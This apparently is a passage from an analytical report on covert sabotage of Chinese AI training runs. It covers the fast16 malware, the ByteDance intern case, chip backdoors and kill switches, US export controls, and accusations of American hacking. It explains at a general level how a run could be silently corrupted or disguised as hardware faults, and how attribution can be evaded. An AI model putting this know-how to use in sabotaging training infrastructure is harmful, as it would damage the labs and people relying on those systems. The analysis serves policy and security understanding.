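Later analysis makes this less likely. *Fast16*, by Symantec, another American security company, confirms LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets but does not confirm PKPM. Symantec found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding nuclear weapon. People who use PKPM to design bridges have little use for such simulations. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that Symantec's researchers think there may be one more target that they could not identify, so PKPM is not completely ruled out.

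The false results made the pressure inside the uranium look too low, so engineers would have concluded that their design had failed and kept trying to fix a problem that did not exist. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that the likely effect was to waste time and resources and lower morale. He doubts that the false results would have led to a faulty device.

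The engineers may well have noticed that something was wrong. Symantec found code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for at least one older version after a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers blamed the new version and went back to the old one, so the attackers added support for that too. To do that, the attackers would have needed steady intelligence about which version the engineers were using. This is an inference from the order of the code, and Symantec presents it as anecdotal evidence.

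#### Who made it

The main evidence for an American connection is a file in a set of NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The file listed traces of other hackers' malware that NSA operators might find on a computer, so that they could avoid interfering with each other's operations. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA therefore knew about the malware and apparently did not regard it as hostile, which is consistent with it belonging to either the United States or an ally.

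Zetter reports that the United States, Israel or another ally probably created fast16. Albright considers Iran the likely target but cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. In *Fast16 Malware*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that the malware is almost certainly state-made and probably American. SentinelOne points to the NSA file and to signs of a well-funded, long-running programme, but names no government.

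In its April 2026 reply, Antiy treats fast16 as a US military operation and criticises SentinelOne for not judging it by international law. Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work but calls its publication psychological warfare, meant to intimidate Iran and other opponents during a crisis in the Middle East. It also argues that SentinelOne profits from US government contracts. But Antiy's technical case relies mostly on SentinelOne's findings and adds little new evidence about who wrote the malware.

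Some of Antiy's claims have not held up well. It treats all three of SentinelOne's candidates as established targets. It also describes changes so small that they often affected only digits beyond the fifth or sixth, but Symantec later found that fast16 could cut values to a small fraction of their correct size. Antiy has a stronger case in disputing SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the best-known malware of this kind. Stuxnet became public in 2010, but its makers were already preparing it in 2005.

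Antiy also says that US military doctrine treats falsifying data, but not copying it, as an attack, and that access gained for spying can quickly be used for an attack. A Chinese lab that found an American intruder in its cluster would therefore have good reason to fear sabotage, even if the intruder had only copied files.

#### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel created the Stuxnet worm to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The worm made the machines spin out of control while the operators saw normal readings. According to Zetter, a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in 2007 and it stayed undetected for three years. The computers were not connected to the internet, so isolating a cluster is not a complete defence if the attacker can recruit someone with access.

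#### How far the comparison goes

An AI training run would be a harder target than the simulations in several ways. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis, describes an operation of this kind as almost impossible without knowing virtually every internal detail of the target. The makers of fast16 had to keep up with about ten software versions over several years. A lab may change its training code several times in one run, as ByteDance did, and any change could disable or expose an intruder's work. A lab can also test an unfinished model on questions with known answers, a check that is unavailable to engineers simulating a bomb they have never built.

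In other ways a training run is easier to corrupt. One more jump in the loss may not seem suspicious in a run with as many as K2-Horizon's. A lab that has put most of its chips into one cluster cannot repeat the whole run elsewhere as a check, but it can repeat a few steps from the same checkpoint and the same text, on machines that share no software or passwords with the cluster. That would catch a constant error but might miss one that appears only now and then.

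### The intern at ByteDance

The closest precedent in AI training comes from inside a Chinese company, ByteDance, which dismissed an intern in August 2024 for disrupting model training. ByteDance said in a public statement, quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*, that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project of its commercial technology team, but that this had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. The company also said that rumours that the damage involved 8,000 chips and cost more than ten million dollars were seriously exaggerated.

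That November, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan and ordered him to return his pay. The outcome of the appeal is not public, according to *双面田柯宇* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

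Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes him as saying that he stopped another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, using a program written by GPT. He said he did this because the other intern kept stopping colleagues' jobs and the team's managers did nothing. He accepted that he should face the consequences of his mistake but denied poisoning anything.

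His former colleagues give a very different account. Before the podcast, people claiming to be among them wrote online that he had attacked the cluster's code for two months, harmed nearly 30 employees and wasted almost a quarter's work, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. After the podcast, former colleagues published a long technical report saying that the attacks lasted nearly five months, from March to 30 July 2024. They say that he secretly altered the training software so that the effects looked like hardware faults and numerical errors. Huxiu warns that this is one side's account. By mid-October 2026 Tian had not publicly responded to the report's new details.

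According to the colleagues, the trouble began in a research project using fewer than 100 chips, where an image model kept producing noise. The researcher in charge spent weeks looking for the cause. Training recovered when he stopped using the team's shared storage and downloaded a fresh copy of the files he needed, but he still did not know what had been wrong with the old copy.

The larger target was Goku, a video model that the team trained on about a hundred machines with several hundred chips. Its training stopped every two or three days at first, and later every two or three hours. The loss repeatedly spiked, and checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce became useless. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock for more than two months. They suspected the network and the software. Tian allegedly attended the daily meetings where they discussed what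 to check next, so he could have changed his methods to evade those checks.

An engineer finally examined one machine that kept malfunctioning and found that someone had changed a standard part of its training software. The machine's access log showed that, apart from the people responsible for it, only Tian had logged in during the relevant period. When a manager questioned him, he said he had only been studying the code.

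Everyone involved has a reason to distort the account. ByteDance would want the public to believe its main models were unaffected, and its description of the affected work as a research project is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's description of Goku as a core product effort. The former colleagues lost months of work and blame Tian for it. Tian has just raised nearly $30 million for a new company. The court awarded ByteDance a sixteenth of what it had asked for, but that may reflect what the company could prove or what the court thought an intern should pay, rather than how much damage he did. Huxiu doubts the motive Tian gave because the alleged methods wasted computing time without freeing it for anyone else, but this assumes the colleagues are right about the methods.

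If they are right, the case is more worrying than fast16 for anyone who runs a training cluster. Goku eventually broke down about as often as Meta's cluster, which was more than ten times its size. Despite this abnormal rate, the engineers took two months to suspect a person. But a foreign agency would not know what was said in the team's meetings, as Tian did, unless it could read the team's messages or had recruited a member of staff. Goku was also small compared with the largest training runs, and the case gave other Chinese labs a reason to check their software for unauthorised changes and restrict who can log in to which machine.

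### How long the delays would be

A simple example shows how much time each kind of attack might cost. Suppose that a run needs 100 days of computation, that the lab saves a checkpoint every hour, and that a restart takes half an hour. On average, a stop comes halfway between two checkpoints. It therefore wastes half an hour of work and another half hour for the restart, an hour altogether. If an intruder causes a certain number of extra stops every day, the run takes:

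length in days = 100 × 24 ÷ (24 − extra stops per day)

With five extra stops, the lab gets 19 useful hours out of every 24, and the run takes about 126 days. The table compares this with other attacks on the same run.

| Event | Added time |
|---|---|
| One stop | About 1 hour |
| Five extra stops every day | About 26 days |
| Corruption found after 20 days, with a clean checkpoint from before it began | About 20 days |
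| Loss of half the chips at the midpoint, with no replacements | 50 days |
| Loss of every checkpoint after 80 days, with no copies | 80 days |

If a lab lost half its chips with 50 days of computation left, the rest of the run would take 100 days, assuming that half the chips do half the work. If the lab replaced the chips after 20 days, it would lose only 10 days. Replacement might take much longer in China, where US export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips. An intruder working only through software would also find it difficult to destroy thousands of chips permanently, so a physical attack is more likely to cause this kind of loss.

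The figure for repeated stops is probably too high for a well-run lab. Meta's cluster stopped once every 2.78 hours but did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, so the average stop lost no more than about 17 minutes. If each stop lost 17 minutes, five extra stops a day would lengthen the 100-day run by only about 6 days. The intruder would also have to keep access to the cluster for more than three months while engineers looked for the cause.

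For silent corruption, the figure is more likely to be too low. It is based on the lab knowing when the corruption began and resuming training as soon as it finds the problem. If the search for the cause took another ten days, with the run paused, the delay would be 30 days. A lab that could not date the corruption might resume from a much earlier checkpoint than necessary, or even start again.

Such delays can be judged against China's lag behind the leading American models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Five extra stops a day would add 26 days to the average gap of about 210 days, or roughly 12 per cent. Even losing half the chips would lengthen the gap by less than a quarter. To double it with stops alone, an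 intruder would have to cause about 16 extra stops a day for over ten months, and no lab could mistake that for ordinary wear.

Even these percentages apply only if a delay to one run holds back China as a whole. Anthropic's disclosures alone name seven Chinese labs. If one lost a month, the others would carry on, and the gap between the best Chinese and American models would grow only if that lab had been about to release the best Chinese model. An attacker could hit several labs, or the same lab several times, but each attack would risk discovery, after which other labs would check their own clusters.

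A delay of a few weeks could still be useful at the right moment. Zetter believes that fast16 and Stuxnet were meant to slow Iran's programme long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. She also reports that Stuxnet continued to do harm after its discovery, because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their computers and equipment. A Chinese lab that found an intruder would have a similar problem, and might have to recheck its machines, software and months of checkpoints before it could rely on them again. That time would be in addition to the figures in the table.

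## Interference through chips, equipment and cloud access

A lab can lock an intruder out of its cluster and reinstall the software, but it can't change how its chips were made. Chinese labs do much of their training on chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. Nvidia, or an agency that intercepted the hardware in transit, could in theory build in a means of interference before it reached the lab. The US government can also slow Chinese training openly by restricting who may buy chips or rent computing power, and it tightened those restrictions considerably in November 2026.

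### What a supplier could do to a run

Arguments about American chips often mix up four things that would affect a training run in very different ways: a hidden backdoor, a disclosed kill switch, location verification, and a supplier's ordinary power to withhold updates, repairs or cloud service.

A hidden backdoor could do the most harm, because the lab would not know to look for it. It might sit in the chip's circuits or in its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. An attacker with access to it might make chips fail or return slightly wrong results. Like faulty chips, tampered chips in a few machines could spread errors to the whole model. But the attacker would need to send the backdoor a signal, and a well-protected cluster accepts little from outside. A backdoor set to act at a fixed time would not need a signal, but its errors would not be tailored to what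 the chip was calculating, so they might do little damage or be easy to notice.

A kill switch could stop a run but not quietly corrupt it. The checkpoints would survive, so the lab could resume on unaffected chips, though a lab that had bought all its chips from one supplier might have to wait for replacements. A kill switch also endangers other customers, because a criminal or another government might steal the means of using it.

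Location verification does nothing to a run by itself. One method sends a chip a question and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light does in a cable:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a server to limit how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds of a request is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. Location verification would become a kill switch only if the maker designed the chip to stop working when it failed the check.

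Withholding updates and repairs would hardly affect a run in progress if the lab owns its chips. Even if Meta had permanently lost a chip in each of the roughly 330 hardware interruptions during its Llama 3 run, it would have lost only 2 per cent of the cluster. Nvidia says it gives no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, so users of smuggled chips already have to manage without its help. A lab that rents its chips is much more vulnerable, because it loses all of them at once if the operator ends its access.

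| Means | Does the lab know about it? | Possible effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor | No | Stops the run or silently corrupts it |
| Disclosed kill switch | Yes | Stops the run until the lab finds other chips |
| Location verification | Usually | None directly |
| Withheld updates and repairs | Yes | Slow loss of chips |
| Withdrawn cloud access | Yes | Stops the run until the lab finds other chips |

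### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that unnamed American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It did not publish a technical finding.

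Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within days. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber pointed to the Clipper Chip as a warning. This was a US government plan in the 1990s for an encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), so his reply may not have reassured the Chinese regulator.

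Nvidia made its denial publicly, so if it proved false, the company would face angry customers and probably lawsuits. The denial is weaker evidence about what an intelligence agency might have done without telling Nvidia. The accusation also suited Beijing's industrial policy. Soon afterwards the government warned Chinese AI companies against buying the H20, citing security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), and it was already encouraging labs to use Huawei's chips. The regulator may have had a real fear, a commercial motive or both.

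Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers who diverted them to China. The authorities usually hid the trackers in the packaging, but in one case they also hid them inside the servers. These trackers report location and play no part in the chips' calculations. Still, the report suggests that American officials can open a shipment of servers, add a device and send it on, and it gave Chinese buyers a better reason for suspicion than anything in the summons.

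The regulator was worried about the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, its main provisions would require location verification for advanced chips, oblige manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. They do not include a remote off switch, although a Chinese buyer might wonder whether the study will recommend one.

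Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia will add physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

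Fleet Intelligence is a lightweight program that customers install on their servers, and it sends basic data about the machines to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. It is neither a built-in GPS nor a remote off switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It can estimate a chip's position from operating data and network delays, but Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A smuggler would presumably not install it. The tool can confirm that a cooperative customer's chips are where they should be, and an inspector can then ask about any that are missing.

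### Precedents in the supply chain

States have tampered with equipment on its way to a buyer before. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked to journalists in 2013 describe how the agency intercepted routers, servers and other network equipment bound for foreign targets. NSA staff installed hidden implants, repacked the goods and sent them on. *No Place to Hide* (2014), by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, includes an internal NSA document from 2010 that describes the practice. In one case, an implanted device contacted the agency several months later.

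An agency therefore does not need the manufacturer's help. The NSA used its implants to spy, though, and copying messages does not harm a training run. Corrupting the run through a cluster's network equipment would be harder, because an implant would have to get its changes past the checks that networks use to detect data damaged in transit. The agency would also have to know which cluster each of the thousands of machines in an order would go to.

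The US rules for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in 2026 may have created an opportunity for a similar operation. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to be independently tested in the United States before going to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone tampered with them there.

The most destructive precedent is Israel's attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. On 17 September 2024, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded, and many of its hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 40 people and injured more than 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through intermediaries under a Taiwanese company's brand. Two months later, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the operation.

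The pager attack on Hezbollah shows that a state can pose as the supplier and that a cautious buyer may miss the tampering. But the pagers only had to work normally until they received the signal, and the attackers didn't need to know anything about the messages on them. To spoil a model, a saboteur has to make chips produce errors that go undetected through months of monitoring. Hezbollah also bought from an obscure intermediary, whereas a large data centre buys from a few well-known makers.

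Smuggled chips are closer to the pagers in this respect. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips had reached China through shell companies and indirect routes in South-east Asia. A lab that buys this way cannot be sure who handled its servers, and it can't easily ask Nvidia to check them.

### Chip sales in late 2026

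US and Chinese rules now both limit how many American chips reach Chinese clusters. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case, but it continued to bar the company's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. That month Chinese officials told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

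Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

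Beijing has been more open to a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, built for professional workstations. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the industry ministry told some companies it intended to approve purchases, and that some executives expected the chip to escape US restrictions. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more than three million in October, worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee delivery. The size of the orders suggests that fear of backdoors does not deter Chinese companies much when they need the chips and the government permits the purchase.

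Congress may soon restrict sales further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources as saying that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. None of the three was law yet. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and require foreign manufacturers to get US permission to service restricted machines already in China. In November the Trump administration had commented on the drafts but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

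### How exposure depends on where a lab trains

The training runs that a US order can stop most directly are those on chips rented abroad. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-east Asian data centres by late 2025, while DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the export bans. Renting abroad gave Chinese labs legal access to chips that Nvidia could not sell them.

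Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States to get a licence if they know that the data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed if their use changes, and it counts the combined computing power of linked data centres that share work. ByteDance's three-month job on 9,600 chips would use nearly thirteen times the limit if those chips were comparable to the H100.

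Some operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If an operator had no licence by then, any run still under way on its chips would have to stop or move. The lab could resume from its latest checkpoint if it had enough chips elsewhere.

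Ordering a cloud provider to cut off a run is closer to sabotage than a sales ban is, because it takes away chips the run is already using. If the order is meant to slow the lab down, the only condition for sabotage in doubt is whether the lab consented, since a lab that rents American chips knows that US law may change. A rule that comes with public notice and the chance of a licence is a refusal of service rather than sabotage. A sudden order in the middle of a run, timed to waste as much work as possible, would be harder to defend.

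The rule may not survive a legal challenge intact. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law authorises every part of the rule. A bill to give the department clearer authority, the Remote Access Security Act, has not passed. Nvidia can put pressure on cloud providers whatever a court decides, because they depend on it for new chips. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026).

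Moonshot AI is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all its overseas computing, the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot is now trying to rent more in Europe, where the same limit applies.

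Z.AI has also fallen behind with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The rule cannot explain the whole delay, because the model was already late when the rule was only days old, and the source also blamed part of the existing delay on American labs' safeguards against distillation.

A lab that owns Nvidia chips in China can keep training after a US order, although it may struggle to expand. If the chips had a backdoor, the lab would be more exposed to it than a lab that uses Chinese chips.

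Using Chinese chips removes the American supplier, but training on them has been difficult. In 2025, at the urging of Chinese officials, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but the team could not complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia chips for training, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek and Z.AI have continued to work with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Until those systems become more reliable, sabotage by an intruder might be easier to mistake for an ordinary fault.

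The new rule is speeding up the move to domestic chips. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, is considering shifting up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. But Chinese factories cannot meet the demand, and the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use Samsung's or TSMC's factories instead. The United States can therefore still limit how many domestic chips a lab gets, but it cannot switch off the ones already in a cluster.

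### What a proven backdoor would cost the supplier

Nvidia has little revenue left to lose in China. Its licensed data-centre sales there were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A proven backdoor would threaten the other 98 per cent, because customers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia would have to assume that their chips had it too. They would also have little reason to believe Nvidia if it said an intelligence agency had added the backdoor without its knowledge.

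It is less certain how many customers would leave, since few other companies can supply comparable chips in large numbers. After the Snowden documents appeared, the network equipment maker Cisco protested to President Obama that the NSA's interception of shipments would undermine confidence in American technology. Cisco is still one of the largest companies in its business. But the NSA had tampered only with selected shipments, and customers would find it much harder to overlook a backdoor designed into every chip of a given type.

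The chance of discovery may also be rising. Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argues in *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* that AI models skilled at finding security flaws make backdoors much harder to hide, and that a manufacturer that preserved one for its government would lose its customers' trust forever. She is writing about fears of Chinese-made products, but her argument applies equally to American ones. It is strongest for software and firmware that a customer can examine, and weaker for flaws in the circuits themselves. An editor's note adds that the risk may be different for customers who keep installing the maker's updates.

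### Covert tampering compared with open controls

Open controls can apparently delay a Chinese lab for longer than tampering it might plausibly miss. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release K4 around January 2027, so a release in mid-2027 would be about six months late. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, five extra stops a day added only 26 days. The six-month figure is one unnamed person's estimate and depends on how much overseas computing Moonshot loses, but it is much longer than 26 days. The rule also affects many labs at once, and Washington can enforce it openly.

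Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips and, for years, by renting them abroad. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this industry has made little progress, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time.

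Beijing is also limiting the supply. Chinese labs could now use the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong if their government let the chips into the mainland. Together, those chips have about 800 times the computing power that triggers the US rule on rented chips.

Export controls also make covert tampering less useful, because they keep chips that could carry a backdoor out of Chinese clusters. Tampering with Nvidia's products would not affect a lab that switches to Huawei chips. A government that relied on hidden access would want China to buy as many American chips as possible, but Congress and the Commerce Department are trying to restrict those purchases. This does not rule out a backdoor, but it makes it less likely that US policy depends on one.

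## What the public record shows

No public evidence up to mid-November 2026 appears to show a US company or agency sabotaging a Chinese training run. No Chinese lab or official seems to have accused the United States of doing so, although such a claim could easily go unnoticed in a little-read technical report. Apart from the dispute over Nvidia's H20, the closest accusations concern China's national time service, DeepSeek's public website, and the theft of emails and other data from Chinese AI companies.

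### The break-in at the time centre

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which generates and distributes the standard time that the country's communications, finance, power and defence rely on. The ministry claimed to have evidence but gave none in its WeChat post, according to Fortune's *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). China's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical report the same day, *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* (2025). The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* originally omitted this report and now carries a correction.

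According to CNCERT, the attackers began in March 2022 by using a flaw in a foreign phone brand's text-message service to monitor the phones of more than ten staff. One was a network administrator, and from his or her phone they got the login for an office computer. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to that computer more than 80 times and used it to map the internal network. They then installed better tools, and by June 2024 they were taking data from the server that checks who may go online.

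The main evidence against the NSA is that the tools used in the attack resemble known NSA tools. CNCERT found that the data-stealing tool closely matched DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, in design and code, and that another tool started itself the same way as known NSA malware. But the Shadow Brokers leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, so other hackers have had years to study and imitate it. CNCERT also listed the addresses of some of the servers controlling the tools, which outside researchers can check. When The Record reported on the case, no ally of China and no private security company had backed the accusation. The NSA told the site that it neither confirms nor denies such allegations.

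The claim of sabotage has less support than the claim of spying. The ministry said the attackers tried to implant the means to paralyse or destroy a high-precision timing system, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). CNCERT also mentions an attempt to attack that system, but it sorts all 42 of the attackers' tools into three types, which keep access, hide communications or steal data. None of these types is for destruction, and CNCERT reports no damage to the time service.

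China's foreign ministry still treats the case as proof that the NSA was preparing in peacetime to disable Chinese infrastructure, and it complained in August 2026 that Washington had never responded (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*). If that reading of the attackers' intentions is right, an attack on a training cluster would be more plausible.

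### The attacks on DeepSeek's website

The January 2025 attacks on DeepSeek hit the AI lab's public service. XLab, part of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, monitored them for nearly a month. The table follows XLab's account in two Global Times articles, *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

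| January 2025 | Main method |
|---|---|
| Five days between 3 and 13 January | Suspected floods of requests through intermediary computers |
| 20 January, and 22 to 26 January | Junk traffic bounced off other people's servers, which multiplied it |
| 27 and 28 January | Requests that imitated ordinary users, with password guessing from the 28th |
| 30 January | Floods from two botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices |

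DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers. The disruption lasted several days, and the company did not identify the attackers or the type of attack, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025).

A flood of this kind overloads a website's network and servers, so real users cannot get through. Those servers run a finished model, whose parameters do not change when it answers a question. The next model trains on a cluster that does not need to accept requests from the public, so the flood would not reach it. The flood could still slow training if the lab moved chips or engineers from the cluster to repair the service. No account of the attacks mentions DeepSeek doing so.

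Password guessing could be more serious, because a correct guess for an engineer's account might let an attacker into the company's own systems. XLab reported the guessing but no successful break-in. In *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访* (Guo and Ma, 2025), Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, said that attackers would certainly try to get inside a target as valuable as DeepSeek and could use the flood as cover, but that there was not yet enough information to judge whether anyone had.

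### From an address to an attacker

The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster claimed the attack on DeepSeek originated in the United States. Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025) notes that the BBC could not verify the claim about American addresses. XLab located most sources of the flood in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. It found that all the addresses used for password guessing were American, but half belonged to virtual private networks, which make a user's traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

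An internet address identifies, at best, the last machine the traffic passed through. An investigator still has to find out who controlled that machine, who paid them, and whether the payer was working for a government.

HailBot and RapperBot, the botnets used against DeepSeek, show how hard it is to identify who ordered an attack. Their operators sell attacks to customers, and each botnet hits more than 100 targets a day, including some in China. HailBot also hits targets in the United States. The owners of the hijacked devices usually don't know their devices are being used. In October 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the world's largest botnet drew most of its power from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. A large attack is therefore likely to include traffic from American addresses, regardless of who ordered it.

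In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, prosecutors accuse a 22-year-old American of developing and running RapperBot. They also say he and an unidentified partner rented it to extortionists, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The person who hired it to attack DeepSeek remains unknown. An intelligence agency could rent a criminal botnet to hide its role, but so could a business rival, an extortionist or a teenager doing it for fun.

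Clues inside malware can mislead too. Xiao saw signs of American culture in RapperBot, and he attributed anti-China smears in HailBot's text to a politically hostile group. But anyone can insert text to mislead investigators. Both botnets also descend from Mirai, whose source code became public in 2016, and Xiao accepts that this makes it harder to trace who is behind them.

SentinelOne has criticised Chinese reports on US hacking for relying heavily on leaked American documents and lacking recordings of network traffic. Antiy replies that this criticism reduces "evidence" to one technical format. Antiy has a point, since a leaked NSA file is also the main evidence linking fast16 to the United States. But an imitator can copy leaked tools, so the likeness to DanderSpritz is weaker evidence than an NSA document about the time centre would be.

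### Spying on Chinese AI companies

Of the American intrusions alleged in public, those that QiAnXin attributes to a group it calls NightEagle came closest to a training run. The group has been active since 2023 and has targeted Chinese chipmakers, AI companies and military industry, according to the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Bulletin. It stole emails, apparently through an unknown flaw in Microsoft's mail server software, and also went after source code and backup storage.

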